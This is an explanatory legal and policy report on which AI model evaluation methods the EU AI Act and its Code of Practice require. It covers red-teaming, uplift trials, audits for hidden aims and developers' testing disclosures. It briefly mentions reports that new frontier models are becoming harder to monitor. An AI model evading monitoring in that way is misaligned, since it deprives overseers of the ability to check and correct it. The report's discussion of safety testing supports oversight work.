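# How mature are frontier AI evaluation methods? Established practice, state of the art and state of science in law

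## The duty to evaluate and the three levels of technical maturity

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. Developers of the most advanced models run evaluations before releasing them, and in the European Union they now have a legal duty to do so. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, refers to the "state of the art" rather than listing the tests it requires. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the code of practice that supplements it explains how to decide whether a particular method qualifies as state of the art.

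Lawmakers chose the open wording on purpose. A policy brief from the European think tank interface describes their dilemma: detailed rules for a fast-moving technology can go out of date before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure what is required. That uncertainty has recently become riskier for companies. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the duty, and three weeks later it sent out its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A July 2026 amendment to the Act gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not defer the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*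 (2026) explains.

The evaluation methods in use fall into seven families:

- Automated capability benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software scores against known answers.
- In model-graded and automated testing, a second AI model scores the first one's output, or writes and runs attacks on it.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists (in virology or hacking, for instance) try to make the model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards.
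- A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with the model and without it.
- Elicitation is technical work to bring out abilities that a plain test would miss, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen material.
- Long agentic task evaluations leave the model to work alone, with software tools, on jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days.
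- Audits of a model's internals look at the numerical activity inside the network for knowledge or aims that its answers do not reveal.

### The wording of the duty and whom it binds

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to "perform model evaluation" with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", meaning deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave. The purpose is to identify and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines as large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

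That phrase contains some tension. A protocol becomes standardised when enough people have agreed on it, which takes time. German courts have accepted that technical standards can lag behind good practice, according to *Standardization and the state of the art* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting. A provider may therefore miss the state of the art if it waits for a standardised test, but the newest test may have no standard protocol.

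Article 55 requires providers to evaluate a general-purpose AI model only if it poses systemic risk. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, quotes the definition of a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Models fall into the systemic-risk category mainly because of the computing power used to train them. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take nearly four months of uninterrupted work to reach the threshold. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University,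 GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all in the systemic-risk category by mid-2025.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue to the Commission that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. Keeping a model in-house is a less certain way to avoid the Act's obligations. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

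The Commission can also change the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Here the phrase can only mean how far AI technology has come. In Article 55, four articles later, it sets the quality that a test must have, so this example does little to settle what the phrase means there.

### What the Code is, and what following it proves

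The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), in particular its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code"), gives more detail. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the expert working groups named on the chapter. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

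The Code's glossary defines model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk that a provider can use at any stage of the assessment, but even this definition doesn't name specific tests. CSET gives benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of what a provider might run. The Code does list the dangers that a provider must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

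Signing is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

A company that signs the Code cannot be certain that it complies with the Act, because the first of the Code's specific objectives states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The second paragraph of Article 55 attaches a presumption of conformity to European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until such a standard is published, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Commentators often mistakenly attribute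 the presumption to the Code. CSET wrote in 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) repeats the claim.

If a provider complies with a harmonised standard, the Commission must start by presuming that the provider meets the duty, as far as the standard covers it. Following the Code gives a provider good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient. It is hard to guess how often this difference will matter. The Commission tells signatories that they can show compliance by adhering to the Code and that this will give them more legal certainty than other routes. Still, a provider could carry out every measure in the Code and later learn that its tests did not reflect the state of the art in the sense of Article 55.

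### The German scale

Lawyers were arguing about phrases like this one long before AI models existed. The scale they cite most comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a dispute over the licence for a fast breeder reactor. The court held that parliament could tie such a licence to existing scientific knowledge and technology without defining what that meant. In its reasoning, it compared three phrases that a legislature can choose from, each stricter than the last. The table gives the test for each level, using a factory smoke filter as the example.

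| Level | Term in German law | Test | A filter for factory smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established practice | Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners accept the method, and it has proved itself in use | The filter that most factories already run |
| State of the art | State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | The method is advanced and has worked in practice, even if most practitioners have not adopted it | A better filter that a few comparable factories run successfully |
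| State of science | State of science and technology | The latest research supports the method, whether or not it is feasible yet | A design that only laboratory results support |

Established practice is the easiest level for a regulator to apply because, in the court's account, authorities need only find out what most practising technicians think. But majority opinion lags behind the technology. Schmitz adds in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that a method at this level need not be the best available, and that German law presumes published technical standards meet this level unless someone shows otherwise.

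The middle level, the state of the art, is harder to define than the table suggests because the sources differ on how much practical proof a method needs. In the English translation of the judgment, the state of the art "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation", which on its own might seem to admit untried methods. German statutes are more demanding. The federal emissions law, which Schmitz quotes, refers to advanced processes whose development indicates their "practical suitability", and it gives special weight to comparable processes that have succeeded in operation. KAN reports nearly the same wording in the German rules on hazardous substances and industrial safety. The judgment and the statutes can be reconciled if a method needs evidence that it works in use, perhaps from a similar installation, but does not need a long record across the whole field. The judges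 acknowledged that this level is difficult for the regulator to apply, because the majority view no longer decides and the regulator has to establish and assess the technical facts itself.

The secondary sources disagree about the top level. According to Schmitz, it covers the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can put it into practice. KAN summarises the same judgment as referring to what is technically feasible at present. Schmitz's reading seems better, because the court described this level as a step beyond the state of the art and connected it with the best possible protection against the dangers of a reactor. If feasibility were the limit, the top level would differ little from the middle one.

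A German court cannot decide what an EU regulation means, so the scale is at most a guide to Article 55. Schmitz, writing about IT security, argues that the scale is abstract enough to apply to any technology and at EU level. Some EU material supports this view. The guide to the Machinery Directive, an EU law on machine safety, describes state-of-the-art solutions as the most effective ones generally available at a reasonable cost, and it does not expect manufacturers to adopt solutions still in development. This standard is close to the German middle level. It is hard to apply to evaluation methods, though, because developers build many of their tests in-house, and a test that its owner never offers to anyone else is not available on a market as a machine guard is.

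The Commission's original proposal for the Act required providers of high-risk AI systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (quoted in Schmitz, *The AI Act, Cybersecurity and the State of the Art*). Article 55 does not include the words "generally acknowledged". This may mean that evaluation methods for the most capable models need not be generally acknowledged, which would rule out the lowest level as a sufficient standard. It may also be an accident of drafting, because lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later in the process. Christoph Winter, the general editor of a new academic commentary on these rules, warns in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

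### Where the Code's definitions depart from the scale

The glossary of the Code defines three terms that look at first like the German levels under other names.

"Best practice" covers methods that are "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the ones that best assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. Established practice in German law also depends on acceptance, but by practitioners in general, whereas the Code counts only the providers, a small group of companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Schmitz notes a similar problem in IT security, where industry associations would like regulators to approve whatever the industry already considers best practice. An established method must also have proved itself in use, though it need not be the best. The Code's definition requires that providers regard a method as the best, but not that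 it has proved itself. If the providers agreed tomorrow that a brand-new test was superior to all others, it would be best practice under the Code but not yet established practice under German law.

The definition of "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" is harder to match to a single German level. The forefront of research sounds like the top level, the state of science, although "state of the art" is the name of the middle level. The forefront of technology sounds like that middle level, which Schmitz places at the "front of technical development". The definition joins the two with "and", adds governance, which has no counterpart on the German scale, and includes no test of success in practice.

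Suppose a university group publishes a method for detecting a model's hidden aims from its internal activity, but the method has worked only on small research models. It belongs to the state of science on the German scale until someone shows it working in a setting comparable to a commercial model. Under the Code's definition, it is arguably at the forefront of relevant research and therefore already state of the art. Whether a signatory may leave it out would then depend on which words in the definition matter most.

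Read literally, "goes beyond best practice" would also mean that a method loses its state-of-the-art status as soon as all providers accept it as the best, even if nothing better exists. The German middle level avoids this problem because it neither requires general recognition nor rules it out. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this result. More likely they meant that the state of the art can be more advanced than what providers currently accept. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo by Eder and colleagues, concludes more broadly from the same wording that experts outside the companies must help decide what qualifies.

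The third term, "appropriate", means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A measure can be appropriate through best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods beyond it. The German scale has no equivalent, because "appropriate" describes how well a measure fits its purpose and can apply at any level of maturity. According to the first recital of the Code, however, appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

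This definition helps somewhat to clarify the previous one. If methods can go beyond the state of the art, then the state of the art is the Code's middle level, as it is in Germany, with best practice below it and more innovative methods above. Other passages fit this order. For example, a provider that wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one must already have run "at least state-of-the-art" lightweight benchmarks on it, which presupposes that such benchmarks exist and work. The European Commission also describes the whole chapter as concrete state-of-the-art practices.

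The argument is not conclusive. The "more innovative" methods could be ones that a provider invents itself, ahead of all published research, in which case the state of the art could still extend to the research frontier. The recitals of the Code also invoke the precautionary principle and call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of managing systemic risk, both of which favour a demanding reading. On balance, the term seems to fit the middle level better, since a provider has to be able to carry out what it promises. But the word "research" in the definition makes it difficult to insist on as much practical proof as the German emissions law requires.

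The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" for use in that chapter only, and the Act does not define it, so the Commission or a court could give the same words another meaning in Article 55. Signatories must still record why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative alternative wherever they rely on one, and give their reasons to the AI Office on request.

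## What each level obliges a developer to run

Two texts make a developer's testing duties depend on a method's level, and both set the requirement at the state of the art. Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a systemic-risk model. Providers that have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have also promised the AI Office a more detailed programme of testing. Neither text names a method that every provider must run, so a provider can agree that a method is state of the art and still have an arguable case for leaving it out.

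### When a method is standardised or state of the art, but not both

Article 55 requires protocols and tools to be standardised as well as advanced, but the newest tests often have no agreed protocol and the most settled ones may be out of date. How serious this conflict is depends on what "standardised" means. If it means that a standards body has adopted the protocol, hardly any provider can comply at present. Formal European standards can take years to develop, as interface points out. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended a duty that almost nobody could perform. The article's wording also counts against this reading, because its second paragraph uses the exact term "harmonised standard" for formally adopted standards, and lawmakers chose a looser term in the first.

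More plausibly, a standardised protocol is a fixed, written procedure that someone else could repeat, so that results are comparable between models. On this reading, a provider can standardise a new method itself by writing down the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules, and keeping to them. Expert red-teaming is harder to standardise because much of its value comes from experts following up whatever looks promising. A provider can still fix the number of experts, the number of hours and the model version, and let the experts choose the attacks. Article 55 includes adversarial testing in the evaluation, which suggests that the lawmakers did not expect every step to follow a script.

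Signatories to the Code have slightly less reason to worry about "standardised", because Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and does not repeat the word. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so a signatory with an excellent method but no written protocol could still be in difficulty under Article 55.

### What a full assessment involves

Under Measure 3.2, a signatory evaluates its model for each systemic risk it has identified. The Code gives examples of suitable methods: question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies, simulations, "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a dangerous trait so that researchers can study it) and proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests whose content is classified. The list ends in "and/or", so no item on it is compulsory. A listed method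 is also not necessarily state of the art, since a benchmark, for example, can be years out of date. The measure requires only one component, open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour as well as checking for known dangers.

Appendix 3.1 requires an evaluation to have internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate within the test setting, and external validity, meaning that the result is a usable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. The evaluation must also be reproducible, meaning that other people should get consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. The glossary suggests ways to show each. For internal validity, these include using large enough samples, repeating runs, reading the model's transcripts closely, and keeping test questions out of the training data. For external validity, a provider can document how the test environment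 differs from the real world.

The glossary defines internal validity as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible", which is closer to the top German level than to the middle one. A signatory therefore has some freedom over which advanced method it uses, but much less over how carefully it uses it. This is harder to satisfy with new methods, because a technique published last month will seldom have been independently replicated. The Code does not require independent replication, since a provider can also show reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and documentation. But a signatory that relies on a research-stage method still has to do the work of validating it.

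Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. A relevant PhD or three years' work in the field would be evidence of this expertise. Teams also need adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse requests. Measure 3.2 does not list audits of a model's internals among its examples, but this appendix provides for the access they require. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, to cover designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A trial with human participants may well take longer, and the provider has to allow for that because the time must suit the method.

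A signatory must run its own tests and also have independent external evaluators test the model (Appendix 3.5). These evaluators cannot depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. If the signatory searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

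The criteria for a qualified evaluator are not yet settled. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office says that its views may change as the field develops. The Commission has also said that when it enforces the Act, it will take into account that external evaluation is a young field whose methods may at first be inconsistent.

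Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to document their evaluations, keep the record for at least ten years, and be able to justify the methods they rely on, but it does not require them to justify leaving a method out. The Code does require such explanations elsewhere. A signatory that replaces a listed security measure with its own must explain why the replacement works, and one that uses no external evaluator must explain why. Signatories have only an indirect duty to explain why they omitted an evaluation method, because they must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and justify in detail, in their report to the AI Office, why the risks are acceptable. A company that skipped the best available test for biological weapons would find it hard to justify accepting the risks.

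### When less advanced testing is enough

According to the Code's first recital, a less advanced method is enough if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. If a model fails even the easiest questions in an old virology benchmark, for example, an expensive uplift trial would add little. But a low score rules out the risk only if the evaluators gave the model suitable prompts and tools, and a cheap test rarely establishes conclusively that they did. The legal basis is also weak, because recitals help lawyers to interpret a text but do not normally create exceptions to it, and Measure 3.2 contains no exception of its own. The recital is of little use for the most capable models anyway, because they do well on basic tests of biology and hacking.

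Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and again if later developments seriously undermine its findings. Throughout the model's lifecycle, the signatory must also run lighter, often automated tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new stage of development. These tests need not meet Appendix 3, so established practice should be enough. If the results are worrying, the signatory must broaden or deepen its testing, or carry out a full assessment.

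Appendix 2 of the Code relieves a signatory of some duties when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, have no known difference in design or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. If these conditions hold, the signatory does not need external evaluators for that risk. The exemption most obviously suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model.

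Under the benchmark condition, a model's scores may exceed the reference model's only "within a negligible margin of error". Two equally capable models will each score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance, and how much allowance is reasonable depends on the number of questions. Suppose the reference model gets 60% of 100 questions right and the new model gets 64%. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.64 × 0.36/100), or about 7 percentage points. The 4-point gap could easily be noise, but the real difference could also be 10 points or more. With 1,200 questions, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the same gap is hard to dismiss as noise. A signatory that has only small benchmarks will struggle to show that its margin of error is negligible.

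### One test at three levels

A test for cyberattack risk could have a model try to break into a full copy of a hospital's computer network while evaluators record how far it gets.

If most evaluators run the hospital test and it has proved to work, it is established practice, and a signatory may run it. If a more advanced test of the same risk exists, the hospital test is sufficient only as a lighter check between full assessments, or where it conclusively rules out the risk. If no better test exists, it is also state of the art on the German scale, which does not exclude widely accepted methods, and a signatory can satisfy Measure 3.2 by running it well.

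If only a few developers run the hospital test but it has worked for them, it is state of the art. A signatory must then run either this test or another that is at least as advanced and covers the same risk. If no such alternative exists, the signatory must run the hospital test. The Code does not require a signatory to justify choosing an alternative separately, though a written comparison of the two tests would be a sensible precaution.

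If the test instead exists only in a research paper that tried it on small models, it is at the state of science. A signatory may run it, but must be able to justify the test if the signatory's compliance depends on the results. The signatory does not have to run it, provided that the Code's "state of the art" corresponds to the German middle level. But if "the forefront of relevant research" includes laboratory results, the signatory must run the test.

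Even the milder reading might oblige a developer to run a research-stage test. Measure 3.2 requires methods that are "appropriate" for the risk, and the glossary allows appropriate methods to go beyond the state of the art. When no proven test can detect a danger, a research-stage test may be the only candidate. A signatory could reply that an unproven test is not suitable either, and could widen its safety margin instead, since the Code already requires a margin that allows for uncertain assessments. That reply seems stronger than the argument for an obligation while the test's reliability is unknown, but it weakens with each successful trial.

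| Level of the hospital test | Provider that has signed the Code | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Established practice | May run it. Enough for a full assessment only if nothing more advanced exists or it conclusively rules out the risk | May run it. Probably falls short of Article 55 if more advanced tests exist |
| State of the art | Must run it or an equally advanced test of the same risk. No express duty to justify omitting it | Must run it or an equivalent, under a standardised protocol. Should expect to explain omitting it |
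| State of science | May run it, and must justify it if relying on it | May offer it as part of its case, but has to convince the Commission that it works |

A provider that has not signed the Code must meet Article 55 directly, including its "standardised" requirement. It cannot rely on the Code's allowances for lighter tests and similarly safe models, because the article mentions neither. It could still propose comparable arrangements as part of the "alternative adequate means" it must demonstrate. The Commission expects such a provider to show why its measures are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code, and has warned that the provider may receive more requests for information. That comparison would reveal any missing test, so a non-signatory may have to justify omissions that a signatory could leave unexplained.

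### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now request information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice", and the formal powers are available if dialogue is not enough. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

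The office has few staff for this work. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 officials, while a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts also supports enforcement, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the office on model testing and evaluation.

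In its requests for information of 24 August, the Commission asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports. It did not write to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and continued silence can lead to a fine.

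In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details after widely reported safety incidents at both companies. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify evaluation results for itself.

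Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties under the Act, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model. It must always find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This requirement could protect a company that misjudges a method's level, because negligence would be difficult to establish if experts disagreed about the method and the company had recorded sensible reasons for its choice.

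As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have issued no decision or fine that interprets "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Its only known use of these powers has been to question companies, and public accounts of those questions focus more on access, monitoring and security than on which tests are advanced enough.

### US state laws and other jurisdictions

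California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its duties depend on the harm categories "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which have no close equivalent in the AI Act, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

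These references point to the lowest level, established practice. "Industry consensus" depends on whether practitioners accept a method, much as "best practice" does in the Code, and formal standards mostly record methods that practitioners have already accepted. Developers are not strictly required to meet even that level, because their duty is to describe their approach accurately and follow it. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model and invokes the same level. A company that tests to the European standard should have little trouble writing a framework that satisfies California, but a framework describing tests that fall well short of Article 55 could also satisfy California.

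Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions they recorded were in binding law. Many governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none has the power to act on what it finds. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for providers in the sample, so other jurisdictions may soon impose a binding duty to evaluate too.

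## The view that industry adoption decides, and how adoption is measured

A regulator could place a method on the scale by counting the developers that use it. A test would then be state of the art if most providers of systemic-risk models ran it.

The best argument for this approach is that it gives companies fair notice. A provider that risks a large fine should be able to work out in advance which tests it needs. Many leading developers publish a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards, with each major model. A provider can read its competitors' cards and see which tests it is missing, whereas it would struggle to predict how a panel of experts would rank the available methods. It would also be hard to fine a company for negligence when it runs the same tests as everyone else.

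Counting the companies that use a method would also be easier for the AI Office than settling technical disputes about what each test measures. Wide use shows that companies can afford a method and fit it into a release schedule, which matters if the state of the art has to be practicable.

The Code also gives this view some support, because its "best practice" depends on what providers accept among themselves. Its drafters drew on industry best practice, among other sources, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, lists types of assessment that are already common. One type compares a new model's scores with those of a model that developers have already evaluated, to judge whether the risk has grown.

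### The comparison with medical devices

Medical device makers must also meet the "state of the art", and their risk-management standard, ISO 14971, seems to favour the adoption view. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes the 2019 edition, which defines the term as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note links the definition to "what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine", which need not be the most advanced solution.

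The institute illustrates the difference with encryption. The key lengths that Germany's information-security authority recommends are state of the art, quantum encryption is still state of science, and WEP, a protocol for securing wireless networks, is out of date. By analogy, an AI developer would have to run the tests that its field generally accepts, but not those still at the research stage.

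The analogy with medical devices is weaker than it looks. According to the ISO note, this standard is sometimes called the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a qualifier that Article 55 lacks. The note also covers acceptance in both medicine and technology, so doctors' views count alongside those of manufacturers. An equivalent for AI would have to include the views of government institutes and independent testers. And because the definition requires consolidated findings, a popular method without supporting evidence would not qualify even for a medical device.

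### What to count

Anyone who measures adoption has to decide whether to count providers or models. Anthropic ran controlled uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. It ran none on the next version, Opus 4.7, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A count of providers would therefore include Anthropic as a user of uplift trials, while a count of models would include Opus 4.6 but not Opus 4.7. Counting models fits the Code better, because signatories must complete a full assessment before each model goes on the market. But it can understate the use of slow, expensive methods that a company saves for large jumps in capability. A reasonable compromise is to count each provider's flagship model and note earlier use separately.

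It also matters whether a company has promised a test, run it, or reported it in enough detail for outsiders to check. Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks, are evidence only of promises. Anthropic's general description of its process includes uplift trials, but the company did not run one for Opus 4.7. Some promises are also conditional. An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic did not put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a comprehensive assessment because it judged that the model did not meet its framework's condition of being "notably more capable". Counting frameworks will therefore tend to overstate adoption. System cards are better evidence of what a company has run, though they are still the company's own account.

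### An adoption matrix for mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, provides the most convenient evidence for a count. Its staff compared nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. For each company's flagship model, they recorded which tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies the company had disclosed. The table sorts those records by method, with four possible entries:

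- "Run" means that the company or an outside tester used the method on the flagship model to assess a severe risk.
- "Unclear" means that the company disclosed relevant testing, but the record does not settle whether it used this method.
- "Not run" means that the company's own account of its testing rules the method out.
- "Silent" means that the institute found no disclosure either way.

| Developer and model | Benchmarks | Model-graded or automated tests | Expert red-teaming | Human uplift trial | Elicitation | Long agentic tasks |
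|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Run | Unclear | Run | Not run | Run | Run |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Run | Unclear | Run | Silent | Run | Run |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Run | Run | Run | Silent | Run | Run |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Run | Unclear | Unclear | Silent | Run | Run |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Run | Unclear | Silent | Silent | Run | Unclear |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
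| DeepSeek, V4 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Several entries were judgement calls. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute did not regard this as risk assessment. Counting it would raise the total for benchmarks from five to six. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants to see whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could change their beliefs more than a comparison without AI did. That resembles an uplift trial, but the participants were the targets of the persuasion, not using the model to do a task. Some of Google DeepMind's other entries rely on its report about the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which the newer model's card refers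 readers to.

The column for model-graded tests reflects gaps in the data more than differences between developers, because the institute did not systematically record who or what graded the answers. Google DeepMind gets a "Run" because it used simulated users to test how often its model behaves manipulatively. Anthropic's automated scan of transcripts may have used a model grader, but the institute's description does not make this clear. Audits of a model's internals have no column because the index has no indicator for them.

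Three of the matrix's nine rows were also out of date within two months, because GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 had all appeared by late July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

Only benchmarks and elicitation are confirmed at a majority of developers, five out of nine. The table's only "Not run" entry is for Anthropic, which is a little unfair because the company disclosed enough about its testing for outsiders to notice the gap. A company that says nothing about a test may never have run it, or may have run it without publishing anything. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external tests before release, while for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral the institute found no public mention of any.

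If silent and unclear cases count as unknown, each share becomes a range. For long agentic tasks, the range is 4 out of 9 (44%) to 9 out of 9, because no company has ruled the method out. For uplift trials on flagship models, it is 0 to 8 out of 9 (89%). The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, since uplift trials are expensive and a company that had run one would have good reason to mention it, but the disclosures alone don't establish this.

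### How the share changes with the denominator

Even if every company disclosed everything, measured adoption would still depend on which companies are counted. Long agentic tasks are an example of how much this choice matters.

| Who belongs in the count | Confirmed users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All nine developers in the index | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Developers in the index with a published safety framework | 4 of 5 | 80% |
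| Developers in the index that signed the Code's safety chapter | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Developers whose disclosures settle the question | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Fifteen providers, if no others use the method | 4 of 15 | 27% |

The last row uses the upper end of the drafters' estimate. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. With so few companies, a decision by one or two of them can turn a minority practice into a majority one.

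Leaving out companies whose disclosures don't show whether they use a method is the worst choice, because it can make almost any method look universal. The Code's definition of best practice suggests counting all providers of systemic-risk models, including Chinese providers that place such models on the EU market. Doing this properly requires knowing which of the nine developers have such a model, which the index doesn't record. Established practice in German law depends on practitioners in general, so the count should also include outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a corporate network. Including them would probably raise the adoption figure for long agentic tasks, since several of them specialise in this work.

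### How much of the testing outsiders can check

The matrix treats a detailed test report and a two-line summary alike. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a stricter measure, a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories. It covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and developers and reviewers can use it as a checklist. Among other things, a report should give the number of questions, the exact model version, the uncertainty of the score and a comparison with human experts.

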